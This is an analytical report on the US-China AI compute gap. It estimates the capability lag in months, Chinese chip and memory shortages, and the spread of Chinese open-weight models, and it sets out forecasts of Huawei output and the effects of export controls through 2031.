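Diminishing returns shrink the difference in scores but not the lag in months. If every tenfold increase in effective compute halves a model's error rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always makes twice as many errors. When the leader's error rate is 20%, the follower's is 40%, and when the leader's has fallen to 2%, the follower's is 4%. The gap in scores shrinks from 20 points to 2, but the follower still needs just as long to reach the leader's current score. In the situation Gundlach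 and colleagues describe, the lag grows because the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's.

That makes converging scores weak evidence about the lag, including those on the preference leaderboard in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), where Anthropic led DeepSeek by only 79 points in March 2026. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up to the paper on meek models, finds that whether the gap shrinks or widens depends on the metric.

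### How American companies divide their compute

A national ratio overstates the gap between individual developers if American chips are split among more developers than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. By ChinaTalk's count, all Chinese companies together used about 2.8 million, so a single Chinese developer with all of that compute would have had more than OpenAI.

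The five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half the world's total. Around half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran products such as recommendation systems. Meta also used many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

However, Chinese compute is also divided among companies. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e was about a tenth of what the United States could have been using. If China's leading developer also had a tenth of its country's compute, OpenAI would have about 6 times as much as that developer, the same as the national ratio. The division of American compute therefore shortens the lag only if Chinese compute is more concentrated, and there is no sign that it is.

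DeepSeek's compute gap with OpenAI was wider than the national gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024, 16 times the roughly 24,500 that SemiAnalysis estimates for DeepSeek and its parent fund. If methods improve by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, the formula gives a lag of 9 to 13 months for a 16-fold gap. R1 was only one to four months behind, so DeepSeek must have had other advantages, such as the ease of copying the first reasoning models.

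### Two readings of the lag

One possible explanation is that compute matters less than forecasters thought. *AI 2027* forecast a lag of three to six months, but it assumed that China would concentrate its compute in a national project with at least half as much compute as the leading American project. The best evidence for this explanation is that China hasn't created such a project, yet Kimi K3 was only four to five months behind.

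K3 also seems too capable for the size of its training run. If the largest American runs were 70 times as large, the formula predicts a lag of 13 months, even when methods become 10 times as efficient each year. To be five months behind, Moonshot would have needed methods about 14 times as efficient as its American rivals', which is more than Epoch AI thinks distillation can provide.

But 70 to 1 may be the wrong ratio. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3 scored close to GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, not Mythos 5. scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that GPT-5.4 had about 1.5 trillion parameters, fewer than K3's 2.8 trillion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute was used to train GPT-5.4. If the American models that K3 matched took much less compute to train than Mythos 5, K3's short lag is less surprising.

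On the other reading, a tenfold compute gap should produce a lag of only months. Epoch AI takes roughly this view. It considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and thinks the capability gap has been fairly stable because the overall compute gap has not changed much. Forecasters who expected a longer lag may have judged the importance of compute correctly but underestimated the speed of progress. Scharre expected a tenfold cost penalty and a lag of two to three years. Under the formula, this means the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of only 2 to 3 a year, which is slower than the growth in physical compute alone.

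The second reading explains the seven-month average better because it requires no special Chinese advantage. It is also hard to refute, since plausible rates of software progress are consistent with a lag of anywhere from 5 to 12 months. But individual models such as R1 and K3 suggest that followers do have some advantage, probably a few-fold gain in efficiency.

A much wider compute gap would help to distinguish the two readings. If the gap grew from 10-fold to 50-fold, the formula predicts that the lag would grow by 5 months if methods improve 10-fold a year, or by 7 months if they improve 3-fold. If the lag didn't change over several generations of models, compute would matter less than the formula assumes. The change during 2026 is too small for this test. The American lead in owned chips probably grew from 12-fold to about 17-fold, which should add less than two months to the lag.

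Restrictions on distillation provide another test. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If distillation has made Chinese developers three times as efficient, losing it completely should lengthen their lag by 3 to 5 months, while ByteDance's lag should hardly change. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, worst at independent laboratories. The results will be hard to interpret because Chinese companies can still learn from other models and are also short of chips.

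A larger Chinese training run would be more informative. The 10-trillion-parameter model that ByteDance is reportedly training could take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the estimate for K3. With methods as good as K3's, the extra compute should shorten the lag by 4 to 6 months. If the model is no closer to the frontier than K3 was, either ByteDance used its compute badly or a shortage of compute was not what held Chinese developers back.

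## Does the compute gap limit how widely Chinese AI is used?

A shortage of chips limits how many customers Chinese AI developers can serve directly, and probably how much research they can do. The shortage has not stopped their models from spreading, because anyone can download the open-weight ones and run them elsewhere. In November 2026, Chinese models handled more than half of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies.

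### Heim's forecast

In the April 2025 article that RAND reprinted, Heim expected China to train competitive models but to have fewer leading developers, run fewer experiments, serve fewer users and pay more to serve each one. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but it makes fewer units, pays more for each and has little capacity to try out new products. Heim also expected China to have less soft power because it could not offer other countries as many AI services or chips.

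Heim described AI systems as "virtual employees". The number an economy can put to work depends on its compute, so he thought the United States, with roughly ten times as much compute as China, could employ proportionally more of them.

That assumes AI workers in both countries need the same amount of compute. Going by active parameters, Kimi K3 needs about a twelfth as much arithmetic per token as Mythos 5, if Nesov's guess about the size of Mythos 5 is right. China could run more workers per chip by using smaller models. But American companies can run small models too, including K3, so the ratio of equally able workers in the two countries should still be close to the ratio of compute.

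Heim's prediction about the number of developers has held up less well. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan all train large models, and Graylin describes them as competing with one another to survive. But none has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, so Heim was right if only the very best models count.

### Signs of a shortage

Chinese researchers say that serving customers leaves them too little compute for research. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he added that meeting daily demand took the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute and left them "stretched to the limit".

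By comparison, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a Chinese developer had a tenth of OpenAI's compute and could spare only 20% of it for research, it would have 1/25 as much research compute as OpenAI. Lin had an interest in asking for more chips, but his account fits Heim's prediction that China would have less room to experiment.

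Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a ten-day trip that included Moonshot's headquarters, similarly reports that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI.

The clearest case of rationing came on 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot announced K3, when the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand was close to the limit of its capacity (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models. A popular launch can overload any company, so this pause alone doesn't prove a lasting shortage.

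Higher prices are ambiguous evidence that the compute gap limits use. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged more than three times as much for K3 as for its predecessor, that MiniMax doubled its prices and that Z.ai raised its prices three times in 2026. But K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2, so most of Moonshot's increase may cover the extra computation. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) attributes the increases to companies wanting a better return on their investment. Z.ai had reason to charge more, because its gross margin on model access was slightly negative in the first half of 2025.

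Z.ai also found a lot more capacity. By the end of August 2026, its platform was processing over 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, while its cost per token had fallen by about 80%, so its total serving cost must have grown roughly eightfold.

Delayed releases are even weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in April that developers were still waiting for DeepSeek's V4, 16 months after V3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027. A lack of chips could explain both delays, but so could technical problems or the work of adapting models to Huawei's hardware.

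Heim's prediction of higher unit costs has better support. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) cites an analysis that found restricted access to the best chips to be the most critical cost burden. Domestic chips have also become more expensive. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000).

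Nvidia's B300 gives about 6 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT does at its new price, up from 3.4 times at the price Epoch AI had guessed. But Chinese companies can't legally import a B300 at the normal price. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market prices for B300 racks had reached $2.8 million by November, and that Nvidia was putting limits on its partners' rentals to Chinese customers.

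Even so, some Chinese chips sit idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that companies leave weaker chips underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. In *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, says that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", because places with cheap power lack customers and capacity that is scarce at peak hours is idle at others. The national total therefore overstates what Chinese developers can use to serve customers.

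### What does the revenue gap show?

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading Chinese companies together earned about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* gives the figures for each company. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated the gross margins in the table, as reported in 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

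| Company | Annualised AI revenue, 2026 | Gross margin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | – |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 45% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% |

The revenue ratio is close to Heim's tenfold compute gap, but that may be a coincidence. Low revenue is also poor evidence of low use, because Chinese companies have charged less. Graylin writes that Chinese models released in early 2026 cost about a tenth as much to use as the leading American ones. If that price ratio held for everything the companies sell, a tenth of the revenue would mean about the same number of tokens. The real volumes probably aren't equal, since much of the revenue comes from subscriptions and Chinese prices have since risen.

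The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba also mostly cover selling access to models. Alibaba's revenue from all AI-related products was $1.8 billion in the second quarter, a rate of about $7 billion a year.

Chinese chatbots are widely used. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen app 170 million and DeepSeek's app 130 million, while ChatGPT has had about 900 million weekly users. According to ChinaTalk's demand-side count, though, casual chat needs few chips. Chinese companies also charge less for subscriptions. Z.ai's chatbot costs 79 yuan (about $12) a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

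The chip shortage hasn't prevented very fast growth either. ByteDance's cloud business handled 49.5% of the tokens that large models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, and earned about $221 million from selling access to models. By July 2026, ByteDance's AI revenue was running at about $4 billion a year. ByteDance probably has more foreign chips to rent than its smaller rivals, so its growth doesn't show that they could expand as easily.

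A lack of compute may reduce Chinese companies' revenue, and low revenue may in turn limit their compute. Rhodium estimates that they will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. The Chinese figure is about 13 times the annual revenue of the leading Chinese developers, while the American figure is less than 8 times that of OpenAI and Anthropic. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

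### Chinese models on other companies' chips

A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't need enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use the model. Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some months of 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

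OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, about 29 times as many as a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of them and three American models for 19 trillion. Chinese models' share was therefore at least 53%, and up to 91% if every model outside the top nine was Chinese. These figures can't be applied to the whole market because they exclude companies' own services, cloud platforms and consumer apps, and so probably leave out most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business.

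Chinese AI models often run on other companies' chips. On one day in September, outside hosts served about 75% of the tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5 on OpenRouter and 70% of those for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026).

A developer that publishes a model's weights can quickly lose most of the business of serving it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 Flash. Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August and published the weights at the same time. Competing hosts appeared within hours, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Z.ai. Total use of the model grew by 17% in those 20 days, but Z.ai's share fell from 88% to 22%, so its traffic fell by 70%. DeepSeek is estimated to receive only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, so its revenue understates that spending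 roughly twelvefold.

American companies have adopted these models mainly to save money. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track. They also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. The chairmen of both committees want to restrict these models, but their main examples come from the companies themselves.

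Airbnb said it runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

Spending data suggest that the shift is still small. According to 李, the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that 89% of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. But open models' share of companies' spending on models fell from 6% to 4%, while their share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%. If these figures cover the same companies, Chinese open models receive about 3.6% of companies' spending on models. Companies pay less than a fifth as much per token for open models as for closed ones. Fortune (2026) reports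 that 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI through the payments company Ramp in July paid for platforms that host open models, up from 4.5% in January.

### AI workers and soft power

Open-weight models undermine Heim's argument about soft power more than his argument about AI workers. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, the extra AI labor contributes to the American economy. Free Chinese models may even increase the American advantage, because the United States has more chips to run them on. Chinese companies still need more compute or more efficient models to use more AI at home.

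Heim expected China's lack of compute to limit the AI services it could offer abroad. Yet by Graylin's figures, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 new models from them. Heim's point about chips has held up better, since Epoch AI found no sign of significant sales of Ascend chips outside China.

It is less clear how much influence these downloads give China. The House committees compare them to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and then found expensive to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. But a Chinese developer can't switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded, and may not know who is using it.

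The committees regard open-weight releases as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Graylin thinks the releases grew out of commercial competition, with Alibaba seeking cloud customers and DeepSeek seeking talented researchers. Scarce compute may be another reason. DeepSeek reportedly uses more than 70% of its compute for training, which would be much harder if it had to serve all of its models' users itself.

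Some developers are now trying to earn money from models that run on other companies' chips. K3's licence requires hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Amazon has agreed to share revenue with Z.ai for GLM-5.3. Moonshot's licence may be hard to enforce because it isn't clear that copyright covers model weights. Companies that use K3 only internally don't have to pay. If such agreements succeed, they could help fund Chinese research with revenue from foreign chips that Chinese companies neither own nor rent.

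## What is forecast for 2027 to 2031?

In current forecasts, the United States has between 3 and 17 times as much compute as China in 2030. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Chinese factories will make and how many foreign chips Chinese companies will buy, smuggle or rent. Until about 2028, the foreign chips matter more because Chinese factories make little HBM today.

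### Why memory limits Huawei

The most detailed forecast covers a single company. In September 2026 Epoch AI modelled how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. For 2026 it expects 1.5 million chips worth 0.88 million H100e, against 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100e for Nvidia. Few of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM:

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.38 million |
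| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.33 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.04 million |

The last column shows each count multiplied by the chip's rated speed, and its total is within about 1% of Epoch AI's. The supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is enough for only a seventh of that total.

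The foreign HBM comes largely from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese companies built up in late 2024, just before the United States restricted sales. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The stockpile will be hard to replace because HBM is scarce everywhere. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. The same four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, so they could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

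Huawei will then depend mainly on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

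Nvidia's lead is the product of two ratios, how much more usable HBM it has and how much more compute it gets from each gigabyte:

| Year | Usable HBM, Nvidia to Huawei | Compute per gigabyte, Nvidia to Huawei | Total compute, Nvidia to Huawei | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 73 | 2.7 | About 200 | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 11 | 9 | About 100 | 1% |

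The memory gap shrinks almost sevenfold, but Huawei's share only doubles because Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to have 256 gigabytes of memory and about 9.6 H100e of compute, or 27 gigabytes per H100e. Huawei's chips would need about 240 gigabytes per H100e. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its transistors will stay about half as dense as TSMC's.

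The Rubin Ultra's memory capacity is uncertain. Early reports put it at one terabyte. If Nvidia had to put that much in every chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Huawei's output would be about 4% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

Smuggled memory would also raise Huawei's output, roughly in proportion to the amount. Epoch AI considers a case where Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. With eleven times the memory, Huawei would make about 11 million H100e instead of 1 million, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The smuggled HBM would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls this scenario implausible. It would require more than 300 times the memory in the 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM that Epoch AI estimates for 2026.

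The 1% figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which needs no HBM and makes up half of Huawei's production in 2026. With those chips included, Chinese memory supports about 0.5 million H100e in 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more for some inference. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

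Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher. If China's memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, they would be making 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100e a year. That is 12% to 18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but only 3% to 5% of Nvidia's 2030 output if Nvidia doubles production in both 2029 and 2030.

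Huawei's chips may improve faster than projected in the detailed model. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, cite an accelerated roadmap that aims for a sevenfold performance gain over two generations, compared with fourfold in the model. If the extra performance needed no extra memory, Huawei's output would rise by at most 75% and would still be less than 2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

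Huawei's bigger hope is to stack logic dies, but it doesn't plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030. Large dies make stacking difficult. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the same defect rate leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working, and about 1% of two-die stacks.

### Forecasts of a rising Chinese share

The AI Futures Project expects China to do much better. A May 2026 draft of the *Europe 2031* compute forecast cites the group's updated projections, in which China's share of the world's AI compute rises from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% by the end of the decade. The American share falls from 87% to 84%, leaving almost none for other countries. The group's *AI 2027* forecast, from April 2025, had China's share staying roughly steady.

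In July, the group published its next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it doesn't replace the 11% and 16% forecasts.

The final version of *Europe 2031* puts China's share of global AI compute at about 15% in 2031, with the United States at a bit less than 70%, Europe at about 5% and everyone else at 11%. It adopts the AI Futures Project's view of China and does not separately estimate Chinese chip production. Its world total grows from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW, but annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The shortage would help China's share, since TSMC depends on those machines and SMIC has to manage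 without them.

Chinese forecasts differ more widely than these. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering expects China's share to rise from 21% to 30% by 2030. He seems to mean all computing, so the figure is weak evidence about AI chips.

The government's plan for AI computing implies a much smaller share. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports a capacity of 2,450 exaFLOPs per second at the end of July 2026 and a plan to quadruple it by 2030. Four times the July figure is about 10 million H100e, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028 alone. The target may be cautious, because at the growth rate of the year to June 2026, official capacity would quadruple in about 16 months.

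### Scenarios that depend on American policy

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the gaps in the controls remain, the United States loosens the controls further, and Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones.

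Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, the same percentages as in McGuire's high case for Huawei. Anthropic also cites a study in which tighter controls give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China.

An 11-fold gap may not be enough to produce the lead Anthropic hopes for. If the leader's effective compute grows 14.4-fold a year, as it would if methods improved threefold a year, an 11-fold gap produces a lag of about 11 months, even without distillation. A 24-month lag would require a gap of about 200-fold. Anthropic expects a compute lead to compound, because more compute allows more experiments and better models help to build their successors. That could lengthen the lag, but Anthropic does not estimate by how much.

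*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's paper to religious doctrine and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, is the clearest test of what drives the gap. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent, under looser and stricter controls. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 licences.

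| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the United States has 70% of the world's compute and five times as much as China, China has 14%, close to the *Europe 2031* forecast. China's share would be 23% if the gap were 3 to 1, and 4% if it were 17 to 1. China can therefore reach about 14% either by using many American chips or by building a successful chip industry of its own.

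American policy and Chinese manufacturing are about equally important. Strict controls multiply the 2030 gap by 3.4 if chip growth is weak, and weak chip growth multiplies it by the same factor if controls are strict. Rhodium Group expects policy to fall between the two scenarios.

### Can 1% and 15% both be right?

A Huawei output of 1% of Nvidia's and a Chinese share of 15% sound incompatible, but they measure different things. The effect is easiest to see for 2026, for which there are estimates of each part:

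| What counts as Chinese in 2026 | H100e added | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | 0.12 million | 0.5% of Nvidia's output |
| All Huawei chips | 0.88 million | 3.8% of Nvidia's output |
| All Huawei chips | 0.88 million | 2.8% of the world's new compute |
| Also smaller Chinese designers, smuggled chips and H200s | 1.43 million | 4.5% of the world's new compute |
| The same chips, measured in GW | – | 9% of the new power |
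| Also newly rented chips, measured in GW | – | 11% of the new power |

The table is based on 32 million H100e of new compute worldwide, with 200,000 from China's smaller designers, 310,000 from smuggling and 40,000 from H200s. Chinese chips count for more in GW because they use 2.5 times as much power per H100e. The last row adds 600,000 newly rented H100e. That number is a guess, because one estimate of all Chinese rentals is about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and another is about the same for 2026. Even without the last row, China's share varies almost twentyfold depending on what is counted.

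China's share in 2031 also depends on whether compute is measured in power or in H100e. If Chinese hardware still needs 2.5 times as much power per H100e, the 15% share of power in *Europe 2031* is only about 7% of the world's computing capacity in H100e. If it needs five times as much, the share is between 3% and 4%. The efficiency gap could well grow, since Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

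The forecasts of power capacity and chip supply still conflict over the next few years. To go from 11.5% of 30 GW to 15% of 370 GW, China has to add about 52 GW, or more than 10 GW a year. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, the 1 million H100e that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would use only about 2 GW. Filling the other 8 GW with Nvidia chips would take about 9 million H100e in a year, more than three times what all Chinese companies were using at the end of 2025. Smaller Chinese chip designers could supply some of the shortfall, but they need the same scarce memory.

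The two forecasts are easier to reconcile by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's 12 million to 18 million H100e would use 12 to 19 GW, even if its chips were twice as efficient as those at Horinger. A Chinese share that falls in 2027 and 2028 and then recovers therefore fits the evidence on memory better than a steady rise. Reaching 15% in 2031 would require something close to Epoch AI's optimistic case, or many more foreign chips.

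### Licences for Nvidia chips

If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in 2027, from about 52 million H100e to 130 million, 1% of it will equal 1.3 million H200s or about 520,000 B300s. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. China would therefore lose little compute compared with 2026 if the United States withdrew the licences. To change the forecast, the United States would have to license millions of H200s or allow Blackwell sales, and Beijing would have to let the chips in.

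Smuggling may already supply more than licensed sales do. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the efficiency of xAI's Colossus 2, that is about 1.8 million H100e, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025. Some of the chips may have arrived in 2026, and older chips would provide less compute per gigawatt.

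Their public evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. But the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

### Chinese memory output

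The key indicator is CXMT's HBM production, which Epoch AI expects to reach 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. With the chips Huawei plans to make that year, matching each additional 1% of Nvidia's output would take about as much HBM as Huawei gets from all Chinese factories. Matching 10% would therefore take roughly a million wafers a month, more than the 600,000 in Epoch AI's optimistic case for the end of 2030. Better yields or chips that need less memory would reduce the number of wafers needed, but SMIC's output of logic dies would eventually become the limit.

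Money alone won't solve this. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that the government wants 80% of the chips in its planned network to be Chinese, and that limited production could delay the 2028 target. Spending the plan's full 2 trillion yuan on Ascend 950DTs, at their current price of about 250,000 yuan, would buy 8 million chips, or 4 million H100e, which is about two weeks of Nvidia's projected 2028 output.

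### American power shortages

Electricity is China's best chance of gaining on the United States without more chips. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid growth in power supply could help it narrow the AI gap. Power doesn't currently limit Huawei, since the chips it produces in 2026 need less than 2 GW, but a shortage could slow American companies.

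*In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast faces* (DIGITIMES, 2026) gives a forecast of 118 GW for American data-centre capacity in 2030. The AI Futures Project's figures imply more than twice as much, about 250 GW (84% of 300 GW). If the United States reached only 118 GW and China still reached 48 GW (16% of 300 GW), the American lead in power would be about 2.5 to 1. The lead in H100e would be about 6 to 1, as long as American chips remained 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones.

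If the United States ran short of power, American companies could also put chips in other countries, and Nvidia would have chips to spare for foreign customers. The shortage would therefore raise China's share much more if Chinese companies could buy or rent those chips.

### Remote access

In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported a forecast that Chinese companies would have remote access to chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. Their rented share of the world's stock would be about 2% in both years, so rentals would grow only about as fast as the total.

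The American rule of 19 November could remove much of that 2%, depending on how many licences the Commerce Department grants. On 23 November the department also added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, according to Rhodium Group.

Suppliers seem to be taking the rule seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. But they point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If the lost capacity in Southeast Asia moves there, most of the 2.8 million H100e could remain available.
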